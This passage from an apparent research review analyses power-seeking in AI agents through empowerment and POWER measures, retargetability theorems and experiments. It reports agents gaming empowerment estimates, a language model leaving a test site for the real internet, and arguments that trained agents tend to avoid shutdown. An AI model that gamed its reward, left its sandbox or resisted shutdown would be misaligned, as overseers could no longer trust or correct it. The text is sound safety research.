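That result is decent support for the claim that more empowerment usually means more ability, but the simulation's setup favoured empowerment. Every outcome was somebody's goal, so an agent could not gain empowerment by controlling useless outcomes, and the worlds were tiny. In further runs, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its goal, and the rank correlation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. If the correlation with goal attainment falls in the same way, it could be much lower in a world of realistic size.

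### Goals that ignore most of what the agent controls

Even the lower bound fails in some settings, such as continuous worlds, where states can be arbitrarily close together. Suppose a robot can put a cup on any of 1,024 spots that all lie within a millimetre of the same point. If we could measure the cup's position exactly, a patient robot would have nearly 10 bits of empowerment. But if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre the cup moves, the rewards for the best and worst spots differ by at most 0.002. Ji and colleagues' Theorem 4.4 generalises this example, showing that empowerment can be as large as we like, even infinite, while the agent's choice makes almost no difference to any reward that varies smoothly.

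Researchers can keep empowerment finite by adding noise to the measurement. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* does this, and also uses a "sensor" that selects which parts of the state the agent tries to control. If the noise is about a centimetre, the robot's 1,024 spots become practically indistinguishable and its empowerment falls from 10 bits to almost zero. This works well when the noise matches the scale on which differences matter. But someone has to know that scale, and their choice of sensor and noise supplies information about goals that empowerment was supposed not to need.

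Some important goals also depend on small differences. Two account numbers that differ in one digit may belong to different people, so a payment with one wrong digit can go to the wrong person. An agent that acts through computers makes many choices like this, so the cup example is a poor guide to how much the agent's bits of empowerment are worth.

The other setting in which the guarantee fails is one where goals favour some states over others. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the rewards in whatever direction they vary least, on a scale where Theorem 4.3 corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. Ji and colleagues prove that the lower bound shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{\lambda}$:

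$$J(s) \ge \sqrt{\lambda}\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

The guarantee disappears at $\lambda = 0$. In their extreme case, an agent can go to any of $K$ places, and all $K$ places have the same reward under any given goal, though that reward varies between goals. The agent has $\gamma\log_2 K$ bits of empowerment, which grows without limit as $K$ does, but it gains nothing by choosing between the places. Their Theorem 4.5 shows more generally that a state can have any amount of empowerment and almost no value for adapting to such goals.

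This limit is more serious than the extreme case suggests. Nearly everything about the world is irrelevant to people's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example that we care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust lies. Any realistic collection of goals will therefore have some direction in which rewards barely vary, which makes $\lambda$ close to zero and the guarantee almost useless. High empowerment may still go with high ability in such a world, as it does when the agent fetches the key, but the theorem doesn't give us a reason to expect it.

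POWER handles this better because it depends on an explicit distribution of reward functions. If none of the goals depends on the dust, control over the dust adds nothing to POWER. Empowerment can take this into account only through the description of the states, as in the Crafter experiments, where only the inventory counted.

Premise 2 therefore depends largely on what the agent controls. Money, tools and access to computers are useful for many human goals, so an empowerment reward that counts control over them would be much more worrying than one that counts control over dust.

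### When most goals recommend the less powerful move

An agent rewarded for POWER instead of empowerment, and so for exactly the ability to achieve many goals, would still behave differently from most agents that have a particular goal. Turner and colleagues' Proposition B.1 describes a world in which one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3.

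These numbers come from a one-way corridor with three rooms. The agent can enter from outside at room 1 or room 2. In each room, it can stay or move on to the next, but it can't go back. The rewards are uniform and the agent is very patient.

| Entrance | Rooms still available | POWER | Probability that it is the best entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Room 2 | 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

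Entering at room 1 keeps every room available. But an agent that knows its reward function also knows which room is best, and in two cases out of three that is room 2 or room 3. Going through room 1 would then take an extra step.

POWER and the probability of being optimal rank the two entrances differently here because POWER is an average, so the size of each loss matters, whereas the probability depends only on how often each entrance is best. When room 1 is best, an agent that entered at room 2 can never reach it and loses 1/4 per step on average. When another room is best, an agent that entered at room 1 loses only a little reward, once. The small loss is more common, but the large one outweighs it in the average. Turner and colleagues describe this as the difference between a mean and something like a median.

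An agent that has to enter the corridor before it learns its goal should therefore go in at room 1. A policy that trains on empowerment first and receives a task later, as in Schneider and colleagues' work, is in the same position. An agent with a fixed goal usually has no reason to give up anything for options it won't use.

An agent whose only reward is empowerment never uses its options. If the reward is calculated over at least two steps, it is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits in room 1, 1 bit in room 2 and 0 bits in room 3. The agent goes to room 1 and stays there forever, which is the best plan for only a third of ordinary reward functions. So agents trained on empowerment are a poor guide to how agents with other goals would behave, even if premise 2 is true and the empowered agent is in the more powerful position.

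The corridor example doesn't affect the case of shutdown, however. The detour arises because both entrances lead to rooms 2 and 3, so an agent can reach them by a longer or a shorter route. Permanent shutdown shares no long-run outcomes with the other side of the fork. When the two sides are separate in this way, Turner and colleagues' average-reward results imply that the side with more options tends both to have more POWER and to be optimal.

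### Options that the agent cannot find

Both measures assume an agent that makes perfect use of its position. In another appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery.

Their worked example gives an agent $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. Half lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that explores at random will soon learn to reach both final states on the left, but on the right it will almost certainly find only the fifth.

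To measure what such an agent can actually achieve, they replace the optimal policy in the definition of POWER with $\text{pol}(R)$, the policy that the agent would follow if it had reward function $R$. For discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, this gives

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^{\text{pol}(R)}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

With uniform rewards, a perfect agent has a POWER of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, where it can choose among three final states. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions also has 2/3 on the left, but only 1/2 on the right. It becomes more powerful by going left, even though the original measure is higher on the right.

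Under this definition, the agent can also gain power without moving, by learning. At the starting point, its power is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach three of the five final states, and 5/6 if it can reach all of them. The definition therefore fits everyday usage better than a measure that assigns a beginner the same power as an expert.

Exact empowerment has the same problem as exact POWER. It is 1 bit on the left and 1.58 bits on the right, however unlikely the agent is to find the actions it needs. A related problem arises when people use an unfamiliar device. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that gives its user the intended result 90% of the time, and a rewired version that swaps the two possible results. An observer can learn 0.9 bits about the user's goal from what happens with either version, but the user of the rewired version never gets the intended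 result. Users regain full control if they work out the swap. Otherwise, they have a lot of influence over the result but can't use it to get what they want.

An estimated reward may do better than an exact one here. Salge and colleagues note that an agent which calculates empowerment from its own model of the world gets only an approximation, distorted by any flaws in the model. The distortion helps in Turner and colleagues' example, because an agent that knows of only one final state on the right will estimate 0 bits there and 1 bit on the left, which matches what it can actually do. A reward based on learned skills, like the one in the Crafter experiments, should have the same advantage. But an agent with such an estimate has little reason to go right and look for the missing actions, so it may never gain the larger set of options that a perfect agent would have.

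## Whether training finds the states with high empowerment

Premise 3 of the argument from empowerment is that training produces an agent that does well on the empowerment reward. The agent has to do well enough to keep its control over the future, but it doesn't have to be optimal. In the four-state example, we can calculate how well it has to do.

### How close to optimal an agent must be

With a discount rate of 0.9, an agent that collects 2 bits at every step has a return of 20, against 2 if it shuts down at its first move. Suppose a trained policy shuts down at its first move with probability $p$ and otherwise stays on forever. Its return is

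$$20(1-p) + 2p = 20 - 18p,$$

so it loses $18p$ compared with an optimal policy. If we know that the loss is below 0.9, which is 4.5% of the best possible return, then $p$ must be below 5%.

This answers the objection that trained agents aren't optimal. It assumes nothing about how the agent makes decisions or which mistakes it tends to make, because any mistake that often led to immediate shutdown would lower the agent's return.

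The bound only covers early shutdown, though. An agent that is off from step 30 onwards loses $20 \times 0.9^{30} \approx 0.85$, so a loss below 0.9 doesn't rule out such an agent. A higher discount rate extends the bound to later shutdowns, but not to all of them. Ji and colleagues used a rate of 0.95 in their Crafter experiments. At that rate, an agent with a constant reward could be off from step 61 onwards and still lose less than 4.5% of its return.

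The bound also depends on how often the choice comes up. If an agent can shut down in only one training episode out of 100, a policy that always does so loses 18 in that episode and nothing in the others. Its average loss is 0.18, so its training score would look excellent.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the agent trains on the exact reward. Suppose it trains on an estimate that gives live states 0.1 bits and the off state 0. Immediate shutdown then loses only $9 \times 0.1 = 0.9$ in estimated reward, and we can infer almost nothing about $p$ from an estimated loss below 0.9. What we can conclude from premise 3 therefore depends on how good the estimates are.

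### Estimating empowerment from experience

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes empowerment directly in small worlds. It alternates between improving the probabilities of the actions and working out which states would result, until the mutual information stops rising. But it has to go through every state and every sequence of actions, and even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible states.

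Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this enumeration with a method now known as VIM. A neural network called a decoder looks at the states where the agent started and finished, and guesses which actions it took in between. If $q(A \mid s, S')$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the actual actions, then

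$$I(A;S'\mid s) \;\ge\; H(A\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(A\mid s,S')\big].$$

VIM trains the decoder to guess better and adjusts the choice of actions to raise the right-hand side. It then uses the resulting value as its estimate of the state's empowerment.

In the four-state example, an agent in a live state that picks its destination at random has $H = 2$ bits. If the decoder always gives the right answer a probability of 1, the estimate is 2 bits. The estimate falls to 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and to 0 at 1/4, which is chance level. If the decoder is confidently wrong and gives the right answer only 1/16, the estimate is −2 bits. True empowerment is never negative, but an agent trained on the −2-bit estimate would do better in the off state, where a decoder that guesses at random scores 0.

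Mohamed and Rezende compared their estimates of empowerment with exact values in worlds of at most 400 states. Both methods found the same point of highest empowerment, and in a world with two rooms the correlation between the estimated and exact values rounded to 1.00. They then tried worlds too large for the exact calculation. With empowerment as the only reward, and looking only five steps ahead, one agent used bricks to wall itself off from flowing lava, and another learned to escape a predator.

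Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, objected that estimates of this kind are often biased, need a lot of data and can become unstable during training. Their own method, LatentGCE, learns a representation of the world in which a sequence of actions has a simple linear effect on the future, plus Gaussian noise. For such a channel, a formula gives the capacity:

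$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p_1,p_2,\dots}\;\frac12\sum_i \log_2\big(1+\sigma_i(s)\,p_i\big).$$

Here $\sigma_i(s)$ measures how strongly the agent's actions can affect the future in the $i$-th independent direction, and $p_i$ is the effort it puts into that direction, out of a limited total. The agent has high empowerment in states where it can strongly affect the future in many directions.

A pendulum is a good test of premise 3 because we know where its empowerment is highest. This is when it stands upright and still, since gravity then helps it reach other positions. Agents trained with LatentGCE swung the pendulum up and kept it there. VIM and a later variational method managed the easier task of moving a ball to the middle of a box, but didn't consistently balance the pendulum. On a related task with a pole on a moving cart, an agent rewarded for empowerment ended up doing about as well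 as agents rewarded directly for keeping the pole upright.

Zhao and colleagues also combined empowerment with an ordinary task. Their agent had to reach a goal through either a short, narrow tunnel or a longer, wider one. It had less empowerment in the narrow tunnel because it kept bumping into the walls. As they increased the weight on empowerment, the agent came to prefer the longer tunnel. So a large enough empowerment bonus can make an agent take longer to finish its task in order to have more control along the way.

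These experiments support premise 3 in worlds simple enough for an expert to say in advance where the agent should go. They don't show that training would find the right states in a world where nobody knows which states those are.

### Two policies that learn together

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues apply an algorithm called SEE ("Skills Estimate Empowerment") to larger worlds. VIM and LatentGCE measure what an agent can do with sequences of actions fixed in advance, whereas SEE uses skills that can respond to what happens along the way. A walking robot, for example, may not get far by following a fixed list of joint movements.

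SEE trains the skill policy, the classifier and the empowerment policy together by repeating these steps:

1. The empowerment policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps of an episode. The skill policy then carries out a random skill for the rest of it.
2. The classifier trains on pairs of states, one where a skill began and one that the agent reached later.
3. The skill policy trains to make its skills easier for the classifier to identify.
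4. The empowerment policy trains on the average expected score of eight random skills from each state it visits.

The switch in the first step is essential. When Ji and colleagues trained both policies separately from the start of each episode, the skills were meaningful, but the empowerment policy no longer reliably reached good positions because the agent had not practised its skills in the places that policy needed to evaluate.

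Ji and colleagues prove that alternating between the second and third steps never reduces the mutual information from a given starting state if the classifier is always perfect. A perfect classifier's average score equals the mutual information. With the classifier held fixed, learning skills is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so improving the policy can't lower the score. Retraining the classifier can then only raise the score, until it again equals the mutual information. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that real neural networks don't meet these conditions.

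Even under these conditions, training can get stuck. Suppose an agent in the four-state example has four skills, two that lead to A and two that lead to B. When the agent is in A, the classifier can narrow the skill down to two, so it gives the right one a probability of 1/2, which is twice chance and scores 1 bit. No skill has ever led to C, so the classifier has no training data from there. If it assigns all four skills equal probability in C, going there scores 0, and the agent has no incentive to try C with any skill. The estimate stays at 1 bit, although the true empowerment is 2 bits.

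Ji and colleagues' skill reward includes a normalising term that discourages the agent from trying new things. To encourage exploration, they leave this term out for the first 30% of training, phase it in over the next 50%, and use the full reward for the last 20%. Without the full term, the reward isn't a lower bound on empowerment, so the agents spend most of their training on a reward that only gradually becomes an empowerment estimate.

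The final estimate also can't exceed $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits, because the reward compares the actual skill with 1,023 random alternatives. An agent already close to 10 bits would gain almost no extra reward by acquiring more control.

### Where the trained agents went

Ji and colleagues tested SEE in two simulated robot environments and in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter. One robot is a four-legged "ant" that shares a closed arena with a ball. They trained the ant with two different definitions of control.

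| Experiment | What counts as control | Training steps per run | What the empowerment policy learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42 features of the ant and the ball | 500 million | Go to the centre of the arena |
| AntSoccer | The ball's position | 500 million | Go to the ball |
| BuilderBench | The positions of three cubes | 100 million | Move a gripper close to the cubes |
| Crafter | 12 features of the agent's inventory | 1 or 2 billion | Gather materials and make tools |

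The results for the robots are averages over five training runs with different random seeds, each tested in 128 randomised environments. They fit empowerment-seeking well. An ant in the middle of the arena can go in any direction without hitting a wall, and a gripper next to the cubes can knock them anywhere. The skills then spread out across the arena, kicked the ball and moved the cubes.

The ball experiment requires less navigation than it may appear to, because the ball starts in the centre of the arena and the ant starts 80% of the way from its usual starting point to the ball. But the skills did kick the ball in different directions, so the agents gained control over it.

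VIM and LatentGCE did much worse in these environments. In the first experiment, both left the ant roughly where it started. When LatentGCE did reach the ball, it sometimes kicked the ball into a corner, where the agent should have had less control over it. Both methods disturbed the cubes but didn't stay close to them.

We shouldn't read too much into the older methods' poor results. Ji and colleagues had to write their own version of VIM, because no public code exists, and adapt incomplete code for LatentGCE. They checked both versions on the pendulum and the ball in a box, with one training run each. LatentGCE found the right states in both tests. VIM failed both, although Zhao and colleagues had found that it could handle the ball, so Ji and colleagues' version may be weaker than the original. This doesn't weaken the evidence that SEE's agents reached sensible positions.

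### Resources, tools and enemies in Crafter

Crafter is the most interesting test because it offers many ways to gain control and nobody can calculate which is best. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced the game, scores agents by 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and placing a table. Some achievements require others first, in chains up to eight levels deep (*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The hardest is collecting a diamond, because the agent must first make stone tools and mine iron.

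SEE's agents unlocked an average of 7 to 8 achievements per episode without any reward for them, across five training runs with 128 new worlds for each. Ji and colleagues put the best earlier result for an agent with only an intrinsic reward at about 5.5, with the same amount of training.

That earlier result comes from *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), which rewards an agent for exploration. Its reward is high when where the agent will end up is hard to predict from the current state and action, which is close to the opposite of empowerment. Since both rewards lead to achievements, the number of achievements is better evidence that an agent has learned to play the game than that it has learned to seek control.

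The amount of training may not have been equal either. The text of *Scaling Empowered Agents* reports one billion steps, matching the earlier work, but the paper's list of settings reports two billion. The algorithm also simulates 0.9 extra steps for every step in that total to train the classifier. By comparison, the original Crafter benchmark allows only one million steps.

More importantly, premise 3 is about the policy with the empowerment reward, but the total of 7 to 8 counts achievements from both phases of an episode. The empowerment policy controls the agent for only 100 steps, after which a skill takes over for up to 900. In one episode that Ji and colleagues describe in detail, the agent collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword in the first phase. The skills then unlocked further achievements, including making a pickaxe, collecting stone, building a furnace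 and defeating an enemy.

The average empowerment estimate also rose steadily during training in all five runs. We would expect this if the agents were getting better at reaching states with many options, but it isn't conclusive, because the estimate would also rise if the skills improved while the agents kept going to the same states.

The most vivid examples of power-seeking rest on less evidence. Ji and colleagues use one training run each to illustrate tool-making, fights with zombies and skeletons, and the building of a "house" from plants and crafting tables. They also show structures that agents built in the other four runs, but these are selected episodes, so we don't know how often agents built anything like a shelter. They list house-building among the skills and say it appeared early in training. If "early" means the first 30%, the reward was still the exploratory version at the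 time.

Even so, the agents clearly did more than survive, unlike the comparison agent rewarded only for staying alive. The game itself may be part of the reason. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent rewarded for empowerment can get stuck playing with a single object that has many controllable states. The authors doubt that a better agent could solve this problem, but they suggest that scarce resources might, by forcing the agent to forage. In Crafter, an agent has to eat, drink and deal with enemies, so it can't stay beside one useful object for long.

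### When the score and the behaviour come apart

The most serious problem for premise 3 is that a high score doesn't always mean an agent has gained control. Ji and colleagues changed parts of SEE one at a time, usually with three training runs for each change, and found mismatches between score and control in both directions.

| Change to the algorithm | Estimated empowerment | What the agent did |
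|---|---|---|
| Ant: classifier learns only from the states where skills begin | High | Moved very little |
| Ant: more flexible classifier | Higher than with standard SEE | Ended far from the centre |
| Crafter: classifier learns from states all along an agent's path | Collapsed | Unlocked many achievements |
| Crafter: exploratory reward throughout | No longer a valid estimate | Unlocked more than 9 achievements |
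| Crafter: full reward throughout | Much lower | Unlocked far fewer achievements |

In the first case, the classifier learned to identify skills from tiny differences in the ant's state, so the skill policy could earn a high score with tiny movements. Like the robot with the cup, the agent learned to earn high reward without gaining any useful control, even though this version's classifier followed the definition of empowerment more closely than the standard one.

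To prevent this, Ji and colleagues add noise to the states that the classifier sees. They also use a restricted classifier that works with the difference between the starting and later states. When they used a more flexible classifier in the ball experiment, the skills barely moved the ball, and the agents explored 280 of the arena's 576 squares instead of 539. A more flexible estimator can therefore make training worse, because the policies learn to exploit whatever patterns it finds.

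The reverse also happened in Crafter. When the classifier learned from states along the whole path, the empowerment estimate collapsed, but the agents still unlocked many achievements. The best agents, with more than 9 achievements, trained throughout on a reward that no longer estimated empowerment. If we judged agents only by their achievements, we would conclude that rewarding something other than empowerment is the best way to produce empowered agents.

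Ji and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by choosing a different classifier for each setting. SEE normally trains the classifier on whole paths for the robots and on the starting states of skills for Crafter. They judged the results by separate measures, such as the ant's distance from the ball, because they knew a high score alone could be meaningless. This is good practice, but it means that people who already knew what an empowered agent should look like helped select the training method. Without that knowledge, researchers would find it much harder to notice an agent earning its reward with tiny movements.

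They also chose which variables count as control in each experiment. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agent-centric learning* that if someone else defines the states, an agent that maximises empowerment may just specialise in the quirks of that definition.

Premise 3 has therefore held in several environments, but only for particular combinations of estimator, variables and training schedule. In the larger environments, no one knows how far the agents fell short of the best possible return.

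### Measuring the empowerment of language models

Language model agents already use websites and other software, so they have far more ways to gain control than an ant in an arena. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) estimated the empowerment of such agents in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They didn't train any agents on empowerment, so their results can't confirm premise 3. But the results show what a training reward based on this kind of estimate might encourage.

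The method, EELMA, uses transcripts of an agent's observations and actions. It estimates how well we could predict a later observation from the current one alone, and how well we could predict it if we also knew the agent's next action. The difference is the information the action adds about the future. EELMA first converts the text into numerical representations that place sentences with similar meanings close together, so that differences in wording don't count as differences in the world.

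This is a kind of effective empowerment, so the score depends on how varied the agent's behaviour is. Song and colleagues therefore gave the agents many different goals, although the estimator never used those goals.

In simple grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between rods, the estimates closely followed exact calculations, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. Agents that reasoned step by step had more empowerment and earned more reward than agents that didn't. Their empowerment was 0.19 bits against 0.01 in a grid world, and 0.29 against 0.09 in the puzzle. The ability to plan evidently helped the agents use the options they had.

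The results were more mixed in WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on simulated websites. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four kinds of site. On three of them, the correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. Shopping sites showed no clear relationship, perhaps because reasoning about prices was harder than getting to the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as how many different states an agent visited, did even worse.

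Some high scores came from undesirable behaviour. On the Reddit tasks, Qwen left the simulated site for real external websites in 40% of its attempts. It failed at its tasks, but the variety of pages it visited raised its estimated empowerment. In a separate test of customer service for a shop, smaller models invented invalid commands, which produced varied error messages. EELMA counted this as influence over the future, so the smaller models scored higher than a larger one, although none of the smaller models completed more than 7% of the tasks.

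A model trained to maximise this estimate could learn to do the same things on purpose, just as the ant learned to make tiny movements. Song and colleagues warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage agents to game the measure or explore unsafely. An agent could earn a high score by leaving a test environment for the real internet, which would be worrying, or just by producing harmless error messages, and researchers couldn't tell which from the estimate alone.

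One experiment came closer to power-seeking in the everyday sense. Song and colleagues changed a shop's administration site so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its task. GPT-4o, with a memory of its previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, while GPT-4o-mini never did. Typing a valid password had an average empowerment of 0.15 bits, compared with −0.11 for an invalid one. The negative value is an artefact of the estimation method. The difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant.

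Song and colleagues suggest using such measurements to spot moments when an agent gains access to more than its designers intended. But they add that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. These agents needed to log in to do their work, so control over the site was a means to completing their task, just as staying switched on is for the chess robot.

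## Power-seeking results that do not need optimality

An empowerment reward is one way to reason about agents that are good but not optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives another that works with ordinary rewards. It keeps the 2021 method of counting permutations but replaces the optimal agent with any "retargetable" decision procedure, meaning one that we can redirect by changing its settings.

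### A ghost, a cherry and an apple

The first example is a cut-down Pac-Man with three possible endings. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can finish with either a cherry or an apple. The setting is a utility function, which gives each ending a number, and there are six ways to assign the numbers 10, 5 and 0.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | How we get this row | Highest utility | Lowest utility |
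|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Starting point | Ghost | Apple |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Swap ghost and cherry in row 1 | Cherry | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Swap ghost and apple in row 1 | Apple | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | New starting point | Ghost | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Swap ghost and cherry in row 4 | Cherry | Ghost |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Swap ghost and apple in row 4 | Apple | Cherry |

An agent that maximises utility dies in two rows and eats fruit in four, which is the same kind of count as in the 2021 paper. The last column shows an agent that minimises its utility. It always makes the worst choice by its own utility function, but it also dies in two rows and eats fruit in four.

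The majority exists because swapping the numbers changes the choice and because there are two fruits and only one ghost, so it doesn't depend on the agent choosing well.

### Each setting that avoids power leads to several that seek it

Let $\theta$ be a setting, such as a utility function, and let $f(X\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set $X$. In the example, $A$ contains only the ghost, and $B$ contains the cherry and the apple. A procedure is simply retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a single permutation $\phi$ that reverses the choice under every setting that favours $A$:

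$$f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta) < f(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

In that case, at least as many members of every orbit favour $B$ as favour $A$.

Multiple retargetability gives a larger majority. It requires $n$ permutations, which may differ from one orbit to another, and three conditions on the settings in the orbit that favour $A$:

- Each of the $n$ permutations turns every such setting into one that favours $B$.
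- The resulting settings are all ones that the procedure is allowed to have.
- Different permutations never produce the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

Theorem 3.6 states that at least $n$ times as many settings in each orbit then favour $B$ as favour $A$. To prove it, suppose that $k$ settings in an orbit favour $A$. Applying the first permutation to them gives $k$ settings that favour $B$. These are all different, because we can undo a permutation. The second permutation gives another $k$, and by the third condition none of these is among the first $k$. After all $n$ permutations, we have $nk$ different settings that favour $B$.

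Without the third condition, we could count the same setting twice. Suppose an odd rule picks the ghost in rows 1, 5 and 6 of the table and a fruit in the other three. In each row where it picks the ghost, swapping the ghost's number with either fruit's gives a row where it picks a fruit. But these six swaps reach each of the three fruit rows twice, so the rule picks a fruit in only three rows, the same number as for the ghost.

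In the four-state example, we can swap the off state with A, B or C, so $n = 3$. This matches the ratio of the 18 permutations that favour staying on to the 6 that favour shutting down. Theorem 3.6 also shows that having more alternatives to shutdown can strengthen the tendency by a definite factor, which Turner and colleagues had left as an open question.

### Which decision rules qualify

Turner and Tadepalli prove that any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities qualifies, provided that $B$ contains $n$ suitable copies of $A$. One such rule is satisficing, which means picking at random among all options above some threshold. With a threshold of 3, a satisficer always eats fruit in two rows of the table and has an even chance of dying in the other four. Death is never more likely than survival in any row, so this counts as a tendency to survive, although the satisficer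 dies a third of the time on average.

An agent that picks one of the three endings at random also qualifies. It eats fruit with probability 2/3 in every row, so no settings favour the ghost and there is nothing to reverse. A rule that always picks the cherry qualifies for the same reason. The term "retargetable" is a little misleading here, since changing the settings affects neither rule.

The setting can be something other than a utility function, such as the number on a die, where a 1 selects the ghost and any other number selects fruit. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers gives $n = 5$.

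A rule that always picks the ghost doesn't qualify, because permuting the settings never changes its choice. Turner and Tadepalli call such a rule "stubborn". A machine that switches itself off after an hour, regardless of its reward, is also stubborn.

The copying condition is also a restriction, because having more options isn't enough. Suppose that when the player goes right, he chooses between two gambles instead of choosing a fruit. One gives him the cherry with probability 60% and the apple with probability 40%, and the other reverses the odds. There are still two options on the right and one on the left, but if the utilities are 10, 10 and 0, the ghost is the best option whenever its utility is 10, because neither gamble is then worth more than 6. That happens in two of the three permutations, so most of them favour the ghost.

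The most relevant rule for trained agents is one that learns from experience. Turner and Tadepalli consider a simple learner, known as a bandit algorithm, that has 100 trials to find the best of five actions. It usually repeats the best action it has found so far, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it tries one of the others. The probability that it never tries the best action is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\right)^{100},$$

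which is about 8% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Since the learner nearly always finds the best action, swapping the rewards of two actions also swaps what it learns. For any particular action, it learns to do something else under at least four times as many reward functions. This is a proper proof about a learning process that can fail. It does need enough exploration, though. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 78%, which no longer guarantees that the learner usually finds the best action.

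### Choosing an action and choosing an outcome

The five actions are the moves available at the start of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose the player will die unless he climbs down a ladder. If each action has its own reward, a bandit learner tends, by four to one, to choose one of the other actions and die. But if the rewards depend on where the player ends up, a planner tends to climb down, because the player can reach most outcomes only by staying alive.

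Theorem 3.6 supports both conclusions because it is about larger and smaller sets, and whether the larger set has anything to do with power depends on what the sets contain. Turner and Tadepalli recognise this and regard retargetability over actions as less concerning, but also less useful in practice.

The theorem doesn't require an agent to choose the best outcome, but it does require one that can reach some outcome other than shutdown and stay there. The random rule that survives most of the time picks an ending at random and then goes there, unlike an agent that makes a random move at every step. Even the agent in the four-state example that moves at random only 4% of the time will almost certainly be shut down by step 1,000, whatever its reward function. Its state at that step is as unresponsive to reward as the rule that always picks the ghost.

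A tendency towards the larger set isn't always a tendency towards POWER, even when the sets contain outcomes. In the one-way corridor, for example, the larger set contains the outcomes of settling in rooms 2 and 3, and the quickest way to reach them is through the entrance with less POWER. The paper's title therefore fairly describes choices like the one between life and death, but not every choice the theorem covers.

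### Getting out of the first room

Turner and Tadepalli use the rest of *Montezuma's Revenge* to connect retargetability with the quality of a learning algorithm. The player starts in a room with a key, which he needs in order to get out. Other rooms contain swords, torches and amulets.

The argument begins with a perfect planner whose reward depends only on the screen it sees at step 1,000. By then the player could be in many different rooms, with many possible scores and sets of items, which means far more screens require leaving the first room than don't. If $m$ times as many do, for some whole number $m$, then at least $m$ times as many reward functions make the planner leave as make it stay.

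But nobody writes a reward function by giving every possible screen its own number. A more realistic reward depends only on the items the player is carrying at the end, with one value for each of the four kinds. A player who stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, and one who leaves can finish with a sword, a torch or an amulet. At least three times as many permutations of the four values therefore lead a perfect planner to leave as to stay. Turner's dissertation gives a general condition for results like this to carry over from outcomes to features such as items: every swap of outcomes must correspond to a swap of features.

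Real learners first have to find the items. DQN, an influential learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game in published tests, from which Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never got the key. If the reward depends only on items, such a learner receives a reward of zero at every step. Its training therefore goes the same way for every set of item values, and it always ends up staying in the first room, however the values are swapped.

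Suppose a better learner can explore the next three rooms and reach a sword. If it stays in the first room, the key must have a higher value than the sword. Swapping the two values then makes it leave to get the sword. According to Turner and Tadepalli, this makes the better learner simply retargetable out of the first room. But their description of the rooms allows the player to finish with both items. If both had positive values, a perfect learner would leave the first room to get both, so the swap matters only for imperfect learners.

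How much a learner explores can determine whether it leaves the first room under most reward functions. Suppose there are 100 possible final screens, one in the first room and 99 outside, and 100 reward functions, each giving a reward of 1 for a different screen and 0 for the rest. A learner that never receives a reward stays in the first room. If it can find only 10 of the outside screens, it leaves under 10 reward functions and stays under 90, although nearly all the screens are outside. If it can find 60, it leaves under 60 and stays under 40.

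Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this holds much more widely. Better algorithms are useful because people can apply them to many different tasks, and some of those tasks require the agent to stay switched on or gain resources. In 2022, they thought the agents of the time weren't dangerous in this way because they couldn't learn the necessary sequences of actions. The account is plausible, but they didn't test it. They inferred DQN's behaviour from its published score, and they expected a stronger algorithm, Go-Explore, to be more retargetable because it was known to explore well. To test the account, one could train both algorithms on many permutations of the item values and count how often each leaves the room.

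### Policies that are almost optimal

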